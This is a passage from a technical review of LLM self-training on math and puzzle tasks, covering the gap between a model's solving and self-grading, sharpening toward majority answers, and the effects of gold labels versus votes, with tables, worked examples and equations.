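Song and colleagues first measured the gap before any self-training. They sampled 128 solutions to each GSM8K test question from base models, which have no instruction training, and had each model grade each of its own solutions once. In one version, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. In the other, the model gave no reasoning, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect" and kept the best-scoring 30% of solutions.

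| Qwen-1.5 model | Sampled accuracy | Gap, verdict after reasoning | Gap, one-word verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.6 points |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.8 points | −2.0 points |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 3.1 points | −0.2 points |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.6 points | 4.8 points |

The smallest model could not tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. Among the others, the gap did not grow steadily with size, partly because a more accurate model has fewer errors to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also divided the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement. With reasoned verdicts, this relative gap was about zero for the smallest model, 14% at 7 billion parameters, 8% at 14 billion and 22% for the largest. Across model families, it tended to rise with pre-training computation, though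 less reliably for instruction-tuned models.

They also had models grade each other's solutions. A stronger verifier increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it, because its mistakes were harder to detect. Self-training makes the generator stronger, so the gap should shrink unless the model's grading improves just as fast.

In the main experiment, Song and colleagues repeatedly trained the four larger Qwen-1.5 models on solutions that passed their own reasoned verdicts. On GSM8K, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four sizes. On MATH, this took up to four rounds. With one-word verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter model started with a larger gap but lost almost all of it in the first round. Training on one-word verdicts sharply raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions, while training on reasoned verdicts changed it less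 on most questions.

Song and colleagues traced part of the first round's improvement to the answer format rather than the model's judgement. Filtering alone would have raised the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to about 57% and 66%, but the trained models did better. The test counted an answer only if it appeared in a particular phrase, and before training the models sometimes gave the right number in another form. Reading the answers more leniently gave higher scores at first, but this difference disappeared after one round.

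A model needs to learn the format only once, so gains from formatting make the first round look better and the later slowdown look steeper. These gains probably matter most for base models such as the Llama-3 that Prasad and colleagues used, although nobody has measured how much of that model's 20-point rise on GSM8K came from formatting.

### Losing rare correct solutions

As the gap closed, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$.

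The same filter can raise a model's average accuracy and reduce the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 3% of the time. Filtering raises the first figure to 71%, but the few correct solutions to the second problem use an unusual method that the model rejects, so the second figure drops to zero. Average sampled accuracy rises from 31.5% to 35.5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would have a 95% chance of solving the second, which the new model can never solve.

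To test whether faulty grading was responsible, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other verifiers. For large $k$, pass@k no longer fell when gold labels selected the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, but it still fell when the 72-billion-parameter model graded them. The larger model also accepted some wrong answers, and training concentrated on them. A more capable judge therefore did not prevent the loss, at least for this pair of models.

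Some self-graded runs keep their rare solutions. Over Qi and colleagues' three rounds on logic puzzles, Gemma 3 4B's sampled accuracy rose by 13 points, while pass@32 stayed between 77% and 79%. On MATH-500, sampled accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, and pass@32 stayed at about 94%. Discarding solutions on which the model's 16 grades disagreed may have protected some unusual ones. It is also possible that rare solutions were lost, but that the loss would show up only with more than 32 attempts.

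### When the model becomes a better judge

The model's grading can improve too. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B grade 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to the puzzles before and after the first round.

| Gemma 3 4B as judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 55% |
| After one round | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 72% |

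These figures give a rough estimate of the gap on puzzles with two or three people, the kind used for training. Before training, the model solved 62.0% of them. If it accepted 52% of its right solutions and 42% of its wrong ones, 66.9% of the accepted solutions would be right, a gap of 4.9 points. After the first round, the model solved 70.9%, and its better grading would raise the accuracy of accepted solutions to 89%, a gap of about 18 points. Yet the first round improved accuracy on these puzzles by 8.9 points and the second by only 3.3.

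The estimate is crude because it comes from 100 solutions and assumes the model's errors are equally common on every puzzle. Preference training can also improve the model by more than the gap, since it uses the rejected solutions too. Even so, a closing gap does not seem to explain the slowdown here.

Label quality did matter. When gold labels replaced the model's grades in the second round, accuracy on the same small puzzles rose to 82.4%. The model may have graded well on average but poorly on the puzzles it still needed to learn. A mixed sample of solutions would not reveal this.

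The smaller Gemma 3 1B improved much less as a judge, from 51% to 57% correct verdicts, and one round of training raised its accuracy on the puzzles only from 7.8% to 8.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the model often rejecting correct solutions, which left few good examples to train on. Before training, it accepted only 16 of 50 correct solutions.

Larger models can benefit more from their own judgement by writing criticism instead of only a verdict. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B criticise and revise its solutions, then trained it on pairs in which revision turned a rejected solution into an accepted one. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8% in one round, compared with 53.6% for a round with gold labels. With the 4-billion-parameter model, revision reached 42.2%, well short of the 46.6% from gold labels. In a sample of 100 solutions by that model, one step of revision corrected 27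 wrong solutions but made 12 correct ones wrong.

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the remaining shortfall as a sign that model-generated supervision is fundamentally weaker than external labels. The 12-billion-parameter result is an exception, at least for one round on one kind of puzzle.

### A model of the slowdown

If training improves both writing and grading, the eventual limit depends on how fast each changes. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two differential equations.

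They measure uncertainty instead of accuracy, and lower uncertainty is meant to indicate greater ability. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of the model's sampled solutions. For the verifier's uncertainty $U_v$, the model writes 16 solutions, grades them and drops those with low grades. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest length-adjusted probability. The model trains on these picks, and $U_v$ is their average negative log-probability.

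The gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both quantities down:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E = kG - b$$

Time $t$ counts epochs, or passes over the training problems. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the gap $G$ improves the solver and the verifier, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$, and $k$ and $b$ describe how the driving force $E$ depends on the gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, and its solution is

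$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right) e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, which need not be zero, and the solver's uncertainty approaches

$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 60 and the verifier's at 40, the solver's falls twice as fast as the verifier's, and the gap eventually settles at 4. As the gap shrinks by 16, the solver's uncertainty falls by 32 to 28 and the verifier's falls by 16 to 24. If the verifier's had stayed at 40, the solver's would have stopped at 44. The solver's final uncertainty is therefore lower when the model starts with a larger gap or when its judgement improves along with its solutions.

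Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten epochs of training with Llama-3.2-3B and three small Phi models from Microsoft. On GSM8K and MATH, the exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The researchers also compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model and found that the one with the most previous training, including reinforcement learning, improved most slowly, as the equations predict for a model whose gap is already small.

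### Adding outside answers early or late

The equations also suggest that improving the verifier with outside data could get past the limit. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the model's own picks with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They introduced these answers all in the first epoch, all in the eighth, or evenly over the ten epochs. An approximate solution of their equations predicts that only the total amount of outside data matters.

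| Accuracy on training problems | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| Own judgement only | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| Outside answers in first epoch | 46.3% | 88.5% | 53.5% | 88.3% |
| Outside answers spread evenly | 46.6% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 88.2% |
| Outside answers in eighth epoch | 45.8% | 88.9% | 51.3% | 87.2% |

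The timing made little difference in most cases. DeepSeek-V3's answers helped on MATH, where its accuracy was 60.5%, well above that of the small models. They brought no clear benefit on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 91.2%, only slightly above what the small models reached by themselves.

Llama-3.2-3B on MATH may be an exception on timing, because it scored 2.2 points higher when the outside data were introduced early rather than late. This difference is larger than the variation Sun and colleagues report for either result. The mathematical argument is also weakest for these two schedules. It relies on outside data having only a small effect in any one epoch, but both schedules introduced them all at once.

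### How far the equations reach

Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the course of training without deriving it from how a neural network learns. They chose its equations by analogy with potential energy in physics. A close fit is only modest evidence for the proposed cause, because an exponential curve with adjustable constants can fit many processes that slow down smoothly. They also show that the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, apart from a constant, but any exponential decay does this.

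A model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In most of the experiments, lower uncertainty was strongly correlated with higher accuracy (−0.85 to −0.99), but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. With one grading method, the accuracy of both Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini eventually fell while they kept growing more certain. Sun and colleagues suspect that these models trained on wrong answers to which they already gave a high probability.

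Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a related result about certainty. In their idealised version of self-training, the reward for a solution is its log-probability under the current model. Let $y_T^*$ be the most probable solution after $T$ rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the chance that the model gives it a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is bounded by

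$$\frac{A + B\,r^{\,T-1}}{\delta\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples per round. $A$ is larger if the favourite solution has a low probability in some round or only a small lead over the runner-up. $B$ is larger if that lead is small or if the original model spreads its probability over many solutions. The factor $r$ is less than 1, so the term with $B$ shrinks by a constant factor each round, while $A$ stays the same. The bound therefore improves quickly at first and then levels off.

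This resembles the accuracy curves from real experiments, and Fu and colleagues present it as an explanation of them. But the theorem only guarantees that the model becomes confident in the solution it favours, even if that solution is wrong for every problem.

The exponential law is also hard to test using accuracy from only a few rounds. If rounds count as equal steps in time, each gain should be the same fraction of the previous one. Iterative RPO's gains on GSM8K were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, so the fractions were 0.28, 0.63 and 0.16. Its gains on MATH were 5.2, 2.2 and 0.9 points, so the fractions were nearly equal, at 0.42 and 0.41.

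Chance could explain why the gains on GSM8K did not shrink by a constant fraction. If every gain had been a third of the previous one, accuracy after rounds 2, 3 and 4 would have been 78.9%, 80.9% and 81.5%. Pang and colleagues measured 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. They also raised the sampling temperature in the third round, so the rounds were not identical. The results neither confirm the exponential law nor rule it out. Even a match would not show that the model's own judgement caused the slowdown, because Pang and colleagues used gold labels to select the solutions.

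### Why gold labels do not remove the slowdown

With gold labels, the filter keeps only solutions with the right answer, so accuracy after filtering is 100% on every problem with at least one right sample. The gap is the share of such problems minus the model's sampled accuracy, and it stays above zero as long as the model makes mistakes on problems it can sometimes solve.

After the third round of Iterative RPO on GSM8K, greedy accuracy was 81.1% and a 32-sample vote was right on 88.2% of the test problems, so at least one sample was right on at least that share. If greedy accuracy again stands in for sampled accuracy, perfect selection would have added at least 7.1 points, but the fourth round added only 0.5. The inequality from *Mind the Gap* then gives an error $\varepsilon$ of at least 6.6 points.

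The loss must therefore have occurred between selecting good solutions and answering new problems well. In this calculation, $\varepsilon$ includes every such failure. The model may no longer make the same kinds of mistakes on the training problems as it does on the test, or it may learn to solve particular problems without learning a method that works on others. Better labels would not help with either, but new training problems might.

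Prasad and colleagues' results on GSM8K also suggest that label errors were not the main obstacle. The second round raised greedy accuracy by 2.9 points with either the model's votes or gold labels. But on Qi and colleagues' puzzles, a second round raised accuracy by 12.5 points with gold labels and 2.6 with the model's grades. The votes on GSM8K were already a reliable guide to the right answer, while Gemma's grades on the puzzles were at first only slightly better than guessing.

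### Tasks where checking is no easier

Self-grading depends on answers being easier to check than to produce, which is not true of every task. Song and colleagues tested this with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The models answered between 6% and 46% of them correctly, but filtering the answers by the models' own one-word verdicts never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. A model that has not learned a fact usually cannot check it by reasoning.

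On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing from grading their own solutions, even though checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Qwen-2 72B was an exception. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17.0 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and had no gap. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to apply even simple rules, and that they could check mathematics better because their pre-training data contained more examples of it.

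Newer evidence shows that models can sometimes recognise correct facts better than they can produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. After each pass over the sentences, they asked the model for the fact and whether a proposed answer was correct. All the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but the gap usually closed with more training.

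Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between recognising and producing the invented facts, because the models' ability to produce them declined faster than their ability to recognise them. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

They found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. If a fact was rare enough, the models could neither recall nor recognise it. The models were better at recognising than recalling facts with somewhat more coverage, and did both well for well-covered facts. More reasoning before the answer did not close the gap between recognition and recall. Song and colleagues' near-zero result on Natural Questions could therefore reflect a mix of facts that the models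 either knew well or did not know at all.

For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it graded its own answers equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be right, 37 points above its recall rate. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, and a model may reject its own wrong answers less often because it already rates them as plausible. The researchers also did not test whether training on the accepted answers would improve recall.

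## Why single answers catch up with a vote that stays put

When Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 for a second round, its greedy accuracy rose, but a majority vote over eight samples did not become more accurate. A shortage of training pairs or a shrinking generation-verification gap would slow both scores, so neither explains why only greedy accuracy improved. Later rounds may make a model more likely to give the answer it already favours, without changing which answer that is.

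### The limit of a majority vote

A vote over many samples settles on the answer with the highest total probability, so its accuracy over $m$ problems approaches a limit, which *Inference Scaling Laws* gives as

$$\text{maj@}\infty = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[a_i^* = \arg\max_a P(a \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $a_i^*$ is the correct answer to problem $x_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The limit is the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most probable one. Sampled accuracy is instead the correct answer's average probability across problems.

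Suppose the correct answer to a problem is already the model's most likely answer, with a probability of 45%, and training raises this to 90%. The accuracy of a single sampled answer doubles, but a majority vote over enough samples was already correct and stays so. The result of such a vote changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely.

### Storing the result of a search

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* as training that moves probability towards responses the model already rates highly. Training a model on its own outputs cannot add information the model lacks, but they argue that it can help because the model may hold useful information that is hard to extract. Computing the probability of a given solution is easy, but finding the most probable solution is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is efficient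 in every case.

A developer can search when a question arrives, by sampling many solutions and keeping the one the model rates highest. Sharpening does this search during training and stores the result in the model's weights, so a single sample later gives what the search would have found. Fang and colleagues likewise say that the vote reward in SeRL is meant to reach the accuracy of a vote with one response.

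The rating is a self-reward $r(y \mid x)$, which depends only on the model. With the same trade-off as in DPO, the ideal result multiplies the base model's probability for each solution, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Huang, Block and colleagues mostly study the log-probability of the solution as the reward, so the sharpened model $\pi_\beta$ becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

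With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ sharpens more.

A vote ignores the route to an answer, so the matching reward depends on the total probability of all solutions that share that answer. If the reward is $\log P(a \mid x)$ and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the probability of each solution by the total for its answer. The totals are then squared:

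$$P_{t+1}(a \mid x) = \frac{P_t(a \mid x)^2}{\sum_b P_t(b \mid x)^2}$$

Squaring never changes the order of the answers, so the leading answer keeps its lead in every round.

### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a test has 100 problems with three possible answers each. On 50 of them, the correct answer has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.2 and 0.1. On 20, the correct answer has 0.45 and the others have 0.35 and 0.2. On the remaining 30, a wrong answer is most likely, at 0.5, while the correct answer has 0.3 and the other wrong answer has 0.2. The table shows the probability of the correct answer over three rounds of squaring.

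| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, correct answer well ahead | 70.0% | 90.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 20 problems, correct answer just ahead | 45.0% | 55.5% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| 30 problems, wrong answer ahead | 30.0% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Sampled accuracy on all 100 | 53.0% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Gain in points | – | 10.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Many-sample vote | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

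In the first row, for example, squaring gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and 0.49 divided by their sum of 0.54 is 90.7%.

The gains shrink even though training works perfectly in every round. The 50 clear problems supply almost all of the first gain and then have no room left to improve. In the third round, the 20 close problems add 3.4 points to sampled accuracy, but the 30 problems whose most common answer is wrong subtract 2.9 points. On those 30, the chance that at least one of eight samples is right falls from 94% to 12%.

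*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar split in Google's Gemma 4 31B, comparing the base and post-trained versions over 128 attempts per task. The base model solved many tasks on some attempts but not others, while the post-trained model solved most tasks either every time or never. Post-training includes much more than repeated self-training, so the similarity does not show what caused the split.

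### How greedy decoding differs

The ScPO experiments measured greedy accuracy, which can behave differently from sampled accuracy because the greedy solution may not end in the most frequent answer.

Suppose a model can begin the cyclist problem in three ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to 40. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to 25, the correct answer. A vote returns 25, which has a total probability of 0.6, but greedy decoding takes the most probable opening and returns 40.

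One round of answer-level sharpening multiplies the probability of the opening that leads to 40 by 0.4, and that of each of the two openings that lead to 25 by 0.6. After rescaling, the first has a probability of 31% and the other two have 35% each. Greedy decoding now gives 25, the right answer, instead of 40. The majority vote was already 25 and does not change.

Sharpening whole solutions can have the opposite effect. If training instead squares the probability of each opening, the opening that leads to the wrong answer, 40, rises from 40% to 47% in the first round and 61% in the second. The vote then switches to the wrong answer, because the right answer's probability was split between two openings.

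Huang, Block and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable solution if that exact text has more than half of the probability, but can fail otherwise. An answer with 60% of the probability may not meet this condition, because several differently worded solutions can share that 60%. Greedy accuracy can therefore stay below vote accuracy even when the model strongly favours the right answers.

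### Why a vote of eight can still move

The limit describes a vote over very many samples, and eight samples may not find the leading answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by $\gamma$ and the model can give $A$ different answers, a vote over $K$ samples returns the leader with a probability of at least

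$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

With three answers, a lead of 0.5 guarantees 95% reliability at 30 samples, while a lead of 0.1 requires 738. The guarantee is cautious, so fewer samples may be enough. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* gives a rule of thumb of about $4/\gamma^2$ samples for a lead of $\gamma$ when the two answers each have nearly half the probability, or 400 samples for a lead of 0.1.

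Sharpening widens the leads, so a small vote picks the leading answer more often. In the 100-problem example, the accuracy of an eight-sample vote, with ties broken at random, rises from 65.2% to 67.3%, then 68.4%, then 69.9%. Accuracy rises from 57% to 99% on the 20 close problems but falls from 23% to almost zero on the 30 problems with a wrong leader, where the vote was right only by luck.

Whether the vote's accuracy rises or falls depends on the balance between these two effects. If only 10 problems had a narrow correct lead and 40 had a wrong answer in the lead, the accuracy of the eight-sample vote would fall from 61.8% to 59.9% over three rounds. Small changes like those in the ScPO experiments can therefore occur even if the leading answer to every problem stays the same.

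As in the cyclist example, a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that, with three or more options, this affects both small votes and votes with unlimited samples. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40%. If a single wrong answer has the other 60%, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time. If two wrong answers have 30% each, it is right 42.4% of the time. With unlimited samples, the vote is always wrong in the first case and always right in the second. Training could therefore improve a vote by spreading a popular wrong answer's probability across several wrong answers, without making the correct answer more probable.

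### Sharpening in practice

Huang, Block and colleagues first tested whether a model's most probable solutions are good. They sampled 50 solutions per problem from seven models on six reasoning and science tests, and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling in every combination of model and test. It beat greedy decoding in only some combinations, but on at least one test for every model. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

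Picking the most probable solution from a larger set of samples sometimes lowered accuracy. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, this method favoured short solutions, which have higher probabilities but contain less reasoning. Majority voting generally improved accuracy more, which supports sharpening answers rather than whole solutions.

They then fine-tuned two models on the solutions that this search selected. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary samples after training, relative to greedy accuracy before training.

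| Model and test | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | +19.2% (± 2.4) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ProntoQA (logic questions) | +12.5% (± 1.1) |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +8.9% (± 5.6) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | +1.8% (± 0.6) |

The results show that training can build some of the benefit of a search into the model. They probably overstate the typical gain, because Huang, Block and colleagues chose combinations of model and dataset in which the search had worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run. Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped sharply at first and took about 90% of the training to recover. On GSM8K, an answer's probability was a poor guide to whether it was correct. The experiments tested only one round of sharpening, so they do not show whether later rounds would add less.

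Sharpening also requires the base model to write its most probable solution often enough for sampling to find it. Huang, Block and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable solution to problem $x$. They prove that the number of samples any sampling-based method needs in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ samples nearly matches this limit, with $N$ of the order of $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ if the method may fail on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems.

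This requirement can be severe for long solutions, because a text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of about 1 in 28,500. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore also consider a looser goal that accepts solutions close to the most probable one. Answers are much easier to cover than texts. In the 100-problem example, the average of 1 divided by the leading answer's probability is only 1.8.

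A DPO-based version of their method also requires the most probable solution to have a clear lead. The number of samples in its guarantee grows with the inverse square of that lead, so halving a small lead requires about four times as many samples.

### Three reasons for growing agreement

Prasad and colleagues suggested three contributing reasons why the winning answer's vote share grows: the model becomes more accurate, preference training makes its solutions less varied, and ScPO trains it to give the vote's winning answer in a single attempt. They did not test these causes separately, but their accuracy figures help distinguish between the three.

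Better problem-solving could explain the first round, when vote accuracy also rose by a large margin. In the second round, the winning answers gained votes but were not correct more often, so most of the growth in agreement must have come from added support for answers that were already ahead.

A loss of variety would produce this stronger support, with gold labels as well as with votes, but it would not by itself explain the rise in greedy accuracy. Lowering the sampling temperature, for instance, reduces variety without changing the most probable token at any step, so the greedy solution stays the same. Greedy accuracy rose in the second round, so training must have changed some of those tokens.

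Transferring the vote to single answers explains both observations. It makes solutions that end in the leading answer more probable, which can change the greedy answer without changing the vote. But on GSM8K the transfer stopped early. Greedy accuracy barely rose in the third round, although the vote was still about seven points ahead. Ideal sharpening would have kept closing that gap. The model may have run out of training problems with useful disagreements, or it may have learned the leading answers to those problems without becoming more consistent on new ones.

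### Do the leading answers really stay the same?

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. They prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, with the remaining probability shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable, so it does not show whether the majority answer changes in practice.

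He and colleagues checked the assumption on four problems. The majority answer never changed, and its probability was between 11% and 22% after five training steps and at least 98.5% after 50. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem at a time, and rewarded solutions whose tokens had a high average log-probability. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain.

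Training on many problems at once gives a different result. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and rewarded answers that agreed with the model's current majority vote. Before training, a vote over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time. After training, single samples were right 68.1% of the time. For a smaller version of the model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

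Sampled accuracy can exceed the limit of a vote if the correct answer is a close second on many problems. But here, even if the larger model were perfect on the problems where the correct answer led, it would need 35% accuracy on the rest to account for its sampled accuracy. If wrong answers had kept their lead on those problems, sharpening should have driven accuracy on them close to zero after 100 passes. So the correct answer almost certainly took the lead on some of them, although a test of 30 problems gives only a rough estimate of how many.

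In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) looked for such changes on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with votes, on the same problems in the same order. On held-out problems, wrong majorities became correct about three times as often as expected from chance differences between samples. They also cite an earlier run in which training on votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%.

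A model's problems share the same parameters, so training on one can change the answer to another. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes this with a small mathematical model in which each problem has two possible answers, and three samples decide the vote. If one answer has probability $p$, training on that problem alone pushes its log-odds by an average amount proportional to

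$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive if the answer leads and negative if it trails, and it fades as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An isolated problem therefore settles on its current leader. With $N$ problems and a shared parameter of strength $\lambda$, the log-odds $z_i$ of problem $i$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F_i + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. Ding uses the equation to explain how a bias towards one answer can spread. It also fits a shared skill that makes the correct answer more likely on every problem. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60% on 70 problems and 40% on the other 30. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shared push towards the right answer on each of those 30 is ten times as strong as the problem's own push towards the wrong one. Training on votes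 can then correct a wrong majority, which cannot happen in the 100-problem example because it treats every problem separately.

### Gold labels with Llama-3 and Llama-3.1

Gold labels should overturn wrong majorities much more directly. In the 100-problem example, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an ideal round with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the probability of the correct answer by $e$, about 2.72, before rescaling. On the 30 problems with a wrong leader, the correct answer rises from 30% to 54% and takes the lead. The limit of majority-vote accuracy therefore rises from 70% to 100% in one round.

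When Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 with gold labels, the vote stayed flat in the second round, unlike in the example. But the example tests the vote on the same problems that were labeled, whereas a real test uses new ones. A gold label can overturn a wrong majority on a training problem without teaching the model a method that works on other problems. The test vote can therefore stay flat even if many majorities in the training set were corrected.

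Gold labels and votes may also change a model in much the same way, since both reward the same solutions wherever the majority is right. For five models, Wilson and colleagues compared the gradients, the directions in which each signal would change the model's parameters. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical. For Qwen3-4B-Base, vote gradients and gold gradients from separate sets of problems had a cosine of 0.600, while two sets of gold gradients had 0.606. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between vote and gold gradients was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

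One wrong label had little effect because each update combined many problems. A problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, and Wilson and colleagues estimated that the vote-based update would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The mistakes pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out.

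This could explain why ScPO and training with gold labels produced such similar curves, but the two studies used different set-ups. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per update, while Prasad and colleagues used batches of 16 pairs and went over the same pairs ten times. With small batches and repeated examples, errors in individual labels are less likely to cancel. The similarity of the gradients also holds only for a single update. Over a whole run, training on gold labels led to higher majority-vote accuracy on held-out problems, while training on votes mainly improved single answers.

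Llama-3.1 further complicates the explanation because its majority-vote accuracy rose on both tests in the second round of ScPO. In the second round with gold labels, it also rose clearly on GSM8K. A larger supply of training problems could account for some of this, but not all.

| Problems used in round 2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ScPO, GSM8K | 6,500 | 10,400 |
| ScPO, MATH | 3,700 | 3,100 |
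| Gold labels, GSM8K | 5,700 | 5,800 |
| Gold labels, MATH | 3,000 | 3,200 |

On MATH, ScPO used fewer problems with Llama-3.1 than with Llama-3, but majority-vote accuracy rose only with Llama-3.1. With gold labels on GSM8K, the number of problems was almost the same for both models, and again majority-vote accuracy rose only with Llama-3.1.

The training method matters as well as the model. When Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on majority solutions alone, the second round lowered its majority-vote accuracy from 65.7% to 60.4% on GSM8K and from 24.4% to 22.6% on MATH. Greedy accuracy on GSM8K still rose, from 48.8% to 52.4%. Answer-level sharpening would cause such a large drop on GSM8K only if a wrong answer narrowly led on many problems, so the training probably turned some correct majorities into wrong ones.

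Vote accuracy can therefore stay flat either because the leading answers stayed the same or because about as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With eight samples per problem, it is hard to tell which happened, because close votes can change by chance. Several hundred samples per problem before and after a round would show which leading answers had changed, and whether Llama-3.1 corrected more wrong majorities than Llama-3 or lost fewer correct ones.

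## When the majority is wrong

Training on votes reinforces the leading answer to a problem whether it is right or wrong. If that answer is wrong, each round makes it more common and the correct answer rarer, as in the 100-problem example, unless what the model learns from other problems changes which answer leads. Once every sample ends in the same wrong answer, the problem no longer affects training, and only training on other problems can correct the mistake.

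Growing agreement also lets more wrong answers into the training data. Suppose a wrong answer to a problem has 40% of the votes and two other answers have 35% and 25%. A 50% threshold excludes this problem. But suppose each round of training on other problems also concentrates the model's answers to this one, as if their probabilities were squared and rescaled to sum to 100%. The wrong answer then rises to 46% after one round and 58% after two, which passes the threshold even though training has added no information about the problem.

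### Errors that more samples can fix

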